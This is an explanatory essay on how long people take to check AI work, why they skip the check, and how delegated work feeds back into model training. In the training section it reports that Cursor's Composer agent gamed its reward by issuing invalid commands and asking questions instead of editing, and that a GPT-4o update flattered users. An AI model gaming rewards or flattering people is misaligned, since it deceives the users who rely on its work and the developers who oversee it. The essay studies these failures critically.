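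AI checking is the most serious challenge to the forecast. In one extension, firms use human or AI checks, whichever are cheaper, and AI checks get cheaper as computing power grows. That alone would eventually close the gap. Catalini, Hui and Wu reply that an AI checker tends to miss the same errors as the agent it checks, so measured results would improve while the work got worse. They represent this with a "correlation penalty", which they assume is much greater than 1 but don't estimate from data. If it turned out to be small, human checking would stop being the bottleneck.

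Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, enjoyed the paper's ideas but asked whether parts of it were "theory slop". The economic theory read to Clark like AI-generated text included more for show than to support the argument, although Clark admits there is no way to know. The paper's acknowledgements thank four chatbots for "scalable execution" and credit the human authors with "intent and verification". Clark is right that some of the equations add little, whoever wrote them, because several of the formal results mostly restate the assumptions.

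In an interview, Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini describes the limit on verification as less fixed than the paper's phrase "biologically bottlenecked" suggests. He says AI keeps making fields other than software measurable too, though he expects frontier research, politics and deciding what is worth doing to stay hard to measure for longer. He thinks better monitoring tools, records of past failures and rules that make firms pay for their risks can turn verification into a finite technological problem. If he is right, the cost to verify will also fall, and the gap will widen only where the cost to automate falls faster.

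## How long people take to check AI work

Few researchers have measured how long people spend checking AI work, although every estimate of what delegation saves depends on it. The basic measure is the checking ratio, which is checking time divided by the time the work would take unaided. If an accountant would need five hours to prepare a tax return but only one hour to check a return that an AI prepared, the ratio is 0.2. The ratio can be higher than 1 for an essay full of factual claims.

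Both times in the ratio, for checking the work and for doing it unaided, are hard to measure. A programmer reviewing an agent's code alternates between reading it, running it and fixing bugs, so the measured time combines reading, testing and repair. It also depends on who is checking. Someone who has maintained a project for years may see in a minute that a patch changes the wrong file, while a newcomer could study it all afternoon and approve it. The unaided time is usually an estimate, because people rarely do the same task twice.

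A low ratio may also just mean that the check was poor, since a quick look often passes faulty work. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write up medical consultations, cites a company's finding that clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while the company's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes, but the company was testing its own product.

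### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's comparison of AI and professional work, provides the broadest timings, covering 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals estimated that they needed an average of 404 minutes per task, and other experts validated these estimates. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to review the results, as recorded by software, which gives a checking ratio of 0.27. The paper also lists a mean completion time of 9.5 hours for the same tasks, which would lower the ratio to 0.19.

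The experts were ranking two or more unlabelled pieces of work, so the 109 minutes isn't quite the time it takes to check one. A manager who gets a single report from an AI has less to read, but has no second version that might show what the first left out.

Patwardhan and colleagues then do a simpler version of the delegation calculation, for a professional who tries the AI once and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

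*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time, *H* the time to do the task by hand and *w* the share of tasks on which experts preferred the model's work. For GPT-5 this comes to about 360 minutes, compared with 404 without AI. The table shows speeds relative to a professional working alone.

| Model | Win rate (*w*) | Model alone, no review | One try, then by hand | Retries until accepted |
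|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as a professional, but review and rework reduced the gain to 12%. Trying a model once saves time only if *w*, the probability that its output is acceptable, is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, where *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the time needed to review the output, and *H* is the time a professional would take to do the task. Since *M* is just a few minutes, that threshold is almost the same as the checking ratio, *R*/*H*. GPT-4o fell well below the threshold, and o4-mini barely passed it.

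These models are old. Experts later rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than the human work just over 70% of the time, and at that rate review would take nearly half the total time. If someone spent 109 minutes reviewing every output, even a perfect model could make this process only 3.7 times as fast (404/109).

The calculation is too harsh on the models in some ways. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing outputs, they most often judged the work acceptable but worse than the human version, so many users wouldn't redo it. The calculation also doesn't count the time employers spend reviewing human work. But it is too generous in other ways, because it leaves out the damage from errors that reviewers miss and because GDPval's tasks came with unusually complete instructions.

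A long review also doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict. Two experts agreed on which work was better only 71% of the time. OpenAI's automated grader, a model trained to make the same comparisons, matched the experts' choices 66% of the time and cost much less.

### METR's trial of experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that measured total working time, run by METR, the nonprofit that had maintainers review AI patches. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

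Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and sometimes spent a long time reading and testing code before rejecting it. Three-quarters said they read every line the AI wrote.

In screen recordings of 44 tasks, the programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, so that is about 11% of the time they would have needed without it. This is not a true checking ratio, because it includes some repair and leaves out testing and debugging, which Becker and colleagues counted separately. The programmers also still wrote some of the code themselves.

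METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long tasks took in either group.

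METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one never finished any of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. The missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is larger. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speed-up of about 20% using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect, compared with 6% overall in the raw data.

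The checking ratio has the same problems. Its denominator, the time a task takes without AI, is getting harder to measure because fewer and fewer programmers are willing to work without it. The numerator is getting harder to measure too, because some programmers now run several agents at once and can't say how much time they spent on each.

Programmers who save time with AI don't necessarily use it to check their work. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), participants took 91% longer to write programs without a language model than with one. Recordings of 35 participants showed no obvious difference in how they checked their code, though the researchers had thought they might use the saved time to test more thoroughly.

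### Code review queues

In most companies, programmers check each other's work through pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that colleagues can read and discuss before they are merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in about ten months, and by then it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

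| Pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention and to have given little of it to most of the extra code, though some of the approvals without comment may have followed a careful reading.

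AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. That period includes waiting, so it can't measure checking time. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It provides little evidence about whether code that works today will be hard to maintain.

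Results from public projects are less consistent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human pull requests. But the person who reviews an agent's work is often the person who told the agent to do it. Agent work gets more independent review than human work if that person counts as an independent reviewer, and less if they don't.

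The largest numbers come from companies with products to sell. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites GitHub's report that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. It also cites Faros AI, which sells analytics software for programming teams. Faros compared periods of low and high AI use among 22,000 developers and found that median time in review rose by 441.5%, while merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Treude and Baltes point out that some programmers now review code inside their conversation with the agent, which leaves no comment on the pull request. The count of unreviewed merges could therefore rise even if someone had read every change.

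### Scientists and untested hypotheses

In experimental science, checking an idea may take months of laboratory work. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. These results are consistent with AI making it easier to generate ideas but not to test them, although the survey can't show that AI caused the backlog.

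In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and that 46% spend more than a quarter. These shares compare checking time with the time saved, whereas a checking ratio compares it with the time the whole task would have taken without AI. If a ten-hour task now takes one hour of prompting and two hours of checking, the scientist saves seven hours. Checking time is then 29% of the time saved, but the checking ratio is 0.2.

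The survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and relied on participants' memories. METR (2026), which has also used surveys, warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In its first trial, programmers were even wrong about whether AI had made them faster.

Usage records don't rely on people's memory, but they miss what happens outside the chat. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request required more expertise.

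### Other professions

Few studies outside software have timed how long people take to check AI work, and those few are small. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) compared three medical device damage reports written with AI to three written without it. With AI, writing took 50% less time and research took 33% less, but the final review took twice as long, so the reports took 30% less time overall. These percentages imply that the final review of an AI-assisted report took between 5% and 27% of the time needed to produce a whole report without AI.

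| Work | What counts as checking | Share of unaided time |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks in 44 occupations | Expert comparison of finished work | 27% |
| Open-source programming | Reviewing and cleaning up AI code | about 11% |
| Damage reports on medical devices | Final review | 5–27% |

The rows measure different activities, so they don't show that code is easier to check than other work. The low figure for programming comes from people who rejected most of what the AI offered, and it leaves out the time they spent testing.

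Nobody appears to have published a comparable ratio for law or data analysis. GDPval includes legal and financial tasks, but its 109 minutes is an average across all occupations. Lawyers also disagree on what a check involves. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports interviews with four lawyers, one of whom compared every sentence of an answer with the contract, while another checked that the key elements were present. The second method is presumably faster but misses more. Translators' work on machine output is better studied, but those studies usually time post-editing, which combines checking with correction.

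### Longer outputs and rarer errors

As models improve, people give them longer tasks and find fewer mistakes in the results. Longer tasks can raise or lower the checking ratio. A checker has to understand the request and its background however long the output is, and this fixed time is a smaller share of the total for a longer output. But a longer output also has more parts that have to fit together. A report with 10 sections has 45 pairs of sections that could contradict each other, and one with 20 sections has 190. The writer keeps track of many of these connections while writing, but a checker has to reconstruct them. In GDPval, win rates also fell steadily as tasks got longer, so reviews of longer tasks were more likely to end in rejection.

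A full check doesn't get shorter when errors are rarer, because the checker still has to read everything. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases and changed only about 8% of the content. Their review time did not fall, because they were responsible for the whole report and had to verify all of it.

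Reviewers spend more time per error caught as faulty outputs become rarer. Suppose a review takes 100 minutes and catches 95% of faulty outputs. If half of the outputs are faulty, the reviewer catches one about every 3.5 hours. If one in a hundred is faulty, catching one takes about 175 hours, or more than four working weeks. The checking ratio is the same in both cases, but the second reviewer spends nearly all of that time checking good work, and it is hard to stay alert for that long.

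Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for habituation in 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Yet the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Reviewers seem to have waited longer to look at the work and then checked it less closely, which is another reason not to treat time in a queue as time spent checking.

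Approval of human pull requests in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient about everything. A follow-up, *Beyond Limits*|

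## Why people delegate work they do not check

People use AI for legal briefs, medical advice and research summaries, and many use the results without checking them, even though this work is hard to check. A lawyer can't establish in a minute that a brief states the law correctly, and most patients can't evaluate a diagnosis at all. The claim that delegation advances fastest where work is easy to check therefore needs at least some revision, and how much depends on why people skip the check.

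### How common unchecked use is

The broadest survey evidence comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The study surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 and found that over half were unwilling to trust AI, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Yet 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. These figures count people rather than tasks, so the 66% could include someone who checks every contract but once sent out an unchecked invitation.

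Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. Usage records in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) show that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Growing trust may explain only part of the rise, because some users were changing a default they disliked, and people who distrust the agent probably give up long before their 750th session.

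Users who kept the permission prompts approved 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Since most commands are harmless, that figure alone doesn't show that nobody was reading the prompts. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

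The testers were not risking their own files, so people working on real projects may be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check. But such a low refusal rate is hard to explain unless most testers had stopped reading the prompts.

Court decisions are a third kind of evidence. Chatbots sometimes invent legal cases, and people cite them in court filings. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It contained 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By early May 2026 it had 1,398. Vaquill (2026), a legal AI company, puts the total on 10 October at 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States. The database has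 grown by about five decisions a day in 2026.

In a separate count of Canadian decisions that flagged non-existent cases, Law360 Canada (2026) found seven in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026.

Neither count gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented cases no judge noticed. Some of the growth may also come from judges looking harder. The counts are still revealing because anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute or two whether a case exists. Deciding whether a real case supports the argument takes much longer, but many of these filers hadn't even checked that the cases existed.

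Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn notes that invented citations persist despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses, so ignorance of the problem can't fully explain why lawyers leave work unchecked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist. It also cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that look up real documents still produced false material 17% to 33% of the time. Lawyers who assume that such a tool has already checked the citations are delegating the checking as well.

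### Reasons for skipping the check

People often leave work unchecked because very little depends on the result. If an agent leaves an item off a team meeting's agenda, somebody will raise it in the meeting. In the delegation formula, a check is worth nothing when an undetected error would be less trouble than redoing the task. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That makes light supervision more reasonable, although somebody still has to notice a mistake before they can undo it.

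Experience can also justify checking less. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A programmer who has carefully read 200 of an agent's patches and found few faults has good reason to spend less time on the next one.

Some people who seem to have stopped checking have just become more selective. Experienced users of Claude Code approved more actions automatically than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. One plan can determine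 hundreds of commands, so a minute reviewing the plan probably prevents more trouble than a minute reviewing any single command.

Some people skip the check because someone else suffers from the mistake. An invented citation wastes the time of the opposing lawyer and the judge, and judges told Bloomberg that the problem distracts them from the merits of cases. The filer may lose much less. Among the 50 latest entries in Charlotin's database in early May, 28 involved people representing themselves, and the database lists no fine for any of them. It lists financial penalties for nine of the 18 lawyers, from $1,000 to $17,200. In another entry, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist, so the arbitrator's carelessness left the parties without a ruling. Catalini, Hui and Wu's model predicts that unchecked work will spread for the same reason.

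Deadlines can make even a quick check hard to justify. Suppose a lawyer has an hour left to file a brief with 40 citations, and each takes two minutes to look up. Checking them all would take 80 minutes, and missing the deadline could lose the case. Frequent interruptions have a similar but milder effect. The payroll company Gusto switched to automated checks because, according to Anthropic, fatigue from permission prompts was leading engineers to bypass them altogether.

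Finally, some users can't judge the output however much time they have. A tenant fighting an eviction without a lawyer may not know how to look up a case, let alone whether it applies. The tenant couldn't write a good brief unaided either, so the realistic alternatives are paying a lawyer or giving up. For the tenant, an unreliable brief may well be better than none, even if the court has to deal with its errors.

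### Utah's prescribing pilots

A pilot in Utah shows how an organisation can reduce checking deliberately. In October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began letting an AI system issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne, under an agreement that temporarily relaxes state rules. Patients submit photographs of their face and answer health questions, and the system chooses from a fixed list of treatments applied to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

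1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
2. In a second stage covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. From then on, physicians review a sample every week.

According to some accounts, the second stage ends at the 500th patient overall, but Nolla's medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that it covers roughly 500 patients after the first stage. Physicians will therefore have reviewed prescriptions for either 500 or about 600 patients before sampling begins.

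Basic statistics shows how much confidence such a record can justify. If the true error rate is *e*, and errors are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* cases is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If a reviewer checks 300 cases and finds no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because at an error rate of 1% the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If a reviewer finds no errors in *n* cases, the upper limit at the same confidence is about 3/*n*.

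| Cases checked, no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Each error a reviewer finds raises the number of cases they have to check to keep the limit at 1%, to about 475 after one error and about 630 after two.

The first 100 patients can therefore rule out only fairly high error rates. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the launch. If they disagree 4% of the time, the chance of no disagreement among 100 patients is under 2%, so the pilot is unlikely to be error-free if every disagreement with a physician counts as an error. Many disagreements between doctors are harmless, and the results will depend heavily on which ones the reviewers count as errors.

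In a Utah pilot, the company Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to process renewals of about 190 medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in the first five months. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one physician had considered 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. Physicians also thought 31% of the system's refusals were too cautious.

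Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives later figures, for January to September, when Doctronic received 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals in which both physicians disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. Those 13 are 0.6% of all requests, but at least 2% of the requests the AI completed, if it completed all 13.

Physicians are supposed to review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out. This rule is sensible because a system may handle blood pressure drugs well and thyroid drugs badly, and an overall average would hide the difference. If physicians found no errors in 250 cases, they could be fairly confident that the error rate for that group was below about 1.2%.

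In April, Utah's medical licensing board nevertheless asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that each agreement was a controlled test and that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This is a good answer for the first stage, but it doesn't settle whether that stage will provide enough evidence to relax the reviews.

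### What a sample can replace

Checking a sample can cost far less than checking everything, because the number of cases needed depends on the error rate one wants to rule out and hardly at all on the total volume. In the earlier delegation example, a check cost $100, so 300 checks would cost $30,000. If they found no errors, a later unchecked task would cost at most about $17 on average ($10 for the instructions, $2 for the run and $5 for a 1% chance of a $500 undetected error), compared with $200 by hand. The savings would cover the cost of the checks within about 165 tasks.

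This works only if the reviewer can recognise errors. A reviewer who catches a quarter of them can find none in 300 cases even when the true error rate is as high as 4%. If the reviewer is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

Careful reviewers can also lack the information they need. The 97% agreement on Doctronic's renewals was based on what the AI had gathered. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, point out that public documents don't show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. Patients need blood tests to take some of the medicines on its list safely. If neither the AI nor the reviewer sees a dangerous test result, they will agree on an unsafe renewal, and more reviews of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

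A track record also applies only to work like the work already checked. It may no longer hold after the developer updates the model or a different kind of patient starts using the service. It puts an upper limit on the likely error rate, but not on how bad an error could be. Continued sampling can detect a rise in the error rate, but slowly. If physicians sampled 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate jumped to 5%, they would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week. At 0.5%, the chance would be under 10%.

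Sampling suits work with many similar cases whose results are known fairly quickly, such as acne prescriptions. Companies can build a similar record for driverless cars from crashes per mile. Sampling is nearly useless for strategy memos. A company that commissions four a year would need 75 years to collect 300, and another two years to learn whether the last one was any good.

### Informed reliance and neglect

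People who skip a check may be relying on AI for good reasons or neglecting a duty. Their reliance is informed if they have evidence of how often the output is wrong and have weighed the harm an error could do, including to others. It is neglect if they could have found this out or checked the output but didn't bother. A programmer who lets a familiar agent run freely on a disposable copy of a project is relying on it sensibly. A lawyer who files a brief without looking up the cases it cites is neglecting a duty. The tenant fits neither description well, having had no practical way to check.

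Usage data can't easily separate people who know that a command is harmless from people who click without reading, and the 97% approval rate includes both. The amount of AI work that people accept in a domain is therefore poor evidence that checking it takes little effort.

Quick checks let people reach informed reliance much sooner, although people also delegate work that is slow to check and may skip checks that are quick. The premise about delegation therefore holds only in a narrower form. At one minute each, 300 checks take five hours. At 109 minutes each, the average time experts spent reviewing professional work in GDPval, they take 545 hours, or more than three months of full-time work. Few customers will spend that long before they start using a tool, so where checks are this slow, they will mostly rely on somebody else's record or on no record at all.

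Software accounts for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample. This is only weak support for the premise that delegation advances fastest where work is easy to check, because programmers built these tools and were the first to use them widely. Coding tasks also involve many separate actions, so counting actions overstates software's share of use.

Delegation also produces less feedback for training when people don't check the work. A developer might be able to use a customer's rejection of a legal brief, but if the customer files the brief unread, there is no feedback unless a judge later finds that it cites an invented case.

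## How delegated work can feed back into training

Delegated work improves a model only if the developer collects records of the work and trains on them. Most models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during use, so a model doesn't automatically learn from its mistake when a customer checks an agent's work and sends it back. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change its weights.

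Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault in a shop's checkout page. For this job to help start a loop, six things have to happen:

1. Delegate: the programmer gives the agent the task.
2. Act: the agent reads files, runs commands and changes the code.
3. Judge: something shows whether the fix worked. The developer needs a usable outcome label, such as a test result or a complaint.
4. Record: the developer keeps the task, the agent's actions and the outcome, and needs permission to train on them.
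5. Update: training makes the useful actions more likely. It has to give credit to the right actions, possibly out of hundreds, and it needs enough jobs for their effect to stand out from chance.
6. Delegate more: the programmer notices that the agent has improved and gives it more work.

Detecting a small difference in success rates can take many tasks. To tell a 51% success rate from a 50% one with reasonable confidence, a developer needs about 20,000 tasks in each group. A law firm that files 500 briefs a year would take 80 years to fill both groups.

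### Cursor's completion model

The code editor Cursor is the best-documented case. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. This is barely delegation, since the programmer can read each suggestion first. But Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day, enough to supply 40,000 examples in about nine seconds.

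Cursor logs which suggestions people accept and reject. In a simplified version of its scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward on average by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

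Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same number of requests, programmers would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Most of the improvement seems to have come from holding back suggestions that programmers would have rejected, which is useful but doesn't show that the model got much better at writing code.

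### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version, turns their responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version for unexpected faults and releases it if the results are good.

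Cursor measured the effect with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest for such a huge amount of data, but they could add up if later rounds brought similar improvements.

Composer also learned two ways to game its reward during training. It uses tools by issuing commands in a fixed format, and Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. In the other case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing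 less and less, and changed the reward.

Both problems arose because the model could avoid a bad score by not finishing the job. Tab's reward is set to zero when it shows nothing, because an unwanted suggestion is worse than none. But if an agent asked to fix a bug also gets zero for doing nothing, it can avoid a worse score by leaving the bug unfixed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users but also harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done will notice it. This is plausible for broken commands, but much less so for a confident but wrong market analysis, which users may never complain about.

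Well-documented loops outside coding tools are rarer. *AgentX* (2026) describes agents that propose and write changes to an industrial recommender system, software that chooses what to show people. Whether each change stays depends on an A/B test on live users, and the system stores lessons from failures to guide later experiments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that companies more often deploy reinforcement learning where repeated decisions produce detailed logs and frequent feedback. It also notes that many papers labelled "real-world" report results only from simulators or past data.

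### What users' behaviour reveals

Developers can get outcome labels from several kinds of signal, and each can mislead them.

| Signal | When it arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | Minutes | The tests may miss errors |
| User keeps the edit | Hours to weeks | The user may not have read it |
| Someone later reverses the change | Weeks or months | Plans may have changed, and many faults never lead to a reversal |
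| Thumbs up | Immediately | The user may like a wrong answer |
| Silence | After a chosen wait | The user may be satisfied, distracted or fed up |

*Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes how Cursor combines some of these signals to compare versions of the software around its models. Cursor's "keep rate" is the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the code after fixed intervals. A language model also reads each user's reply for signs that the agent failed, such as a pasted error message, or succeeded, such as a move to the next feature.

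At Cursor, the absence of a complaint can count in the agent's favour. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the completion loop that does the opposite, recording a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Both choices are reasonable for their product, but if a phone call interrupts the programmer, the ten-second rule can train the completion model to treat a good suggestion as a bad one. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) instead collects satisfaction ratings from users and trains a model to predict the missing ones.

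Acceptance also depends on who is using the tool. Cursor studied tens of thousands of its users and found that they accepted agents' code about 6% more often for each standard deviation of extra experience. More experienced programmers may ask for things that agents do well, or may be better at recognising good code. An AI developer that ignores this could mistake a change in its customers for a change in the model.

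None of these signals shows which of the agent's actions deserves the credit. Cursor partly addressed this problem when training the model that searches a codebase for relevant material. Cursor gave records of past agent sessions to a language model, which ranked what would have been most helpful to find at each step, and then trained the search model on those rankings. If the rankings are good, this feedback is much more precise than a single verdict on the whole session.

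### Why approval can reward pleasing people

A user knows immediately whether an answer is pleasant, but may not learn for months whether it is right. If 100 people each showed a chatbot a weak business plan, and 70 would give a thumbs up to praise but only 40 to accurate criticism, training on their ratings would make the chatbot more likely to praise weak plans.

The same people would rate code more accurately, because praise would not sway them if the program crashed the first time they ran it. Approval is therefore least reliable for work that is hard to check, where developers also have few better signals.

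OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's early assessment that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping such behaviour in check.

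OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The A/B test is more worrying because, like the ratings, it measured approval, so it was unlikely to catch the problem.

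### Who lets developers use their data

An accurate label helps a developer improve a model only if the developer is allowed to train on it. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on interactions with the personal plans of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless the user opts out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) lists prompts, outputs, code snippets and the surrounding context among the data GitHub collects. The change excludes business and enterprise customers. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, earlier tests with data from Microsoft employees raised acceptance rates.

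According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company doesn't train on customers' data when a setting called Privacy Mode is on, but may train on their code, prompts and actions when it is off. Cursor's agreements also bar outside model providers from training on the data of customers in Privacy Mode, so a laboratory can supply the model that does the work without getting any training data from it. The rival code editor Zed doesn't allow training on customer data unless the customer opts in.

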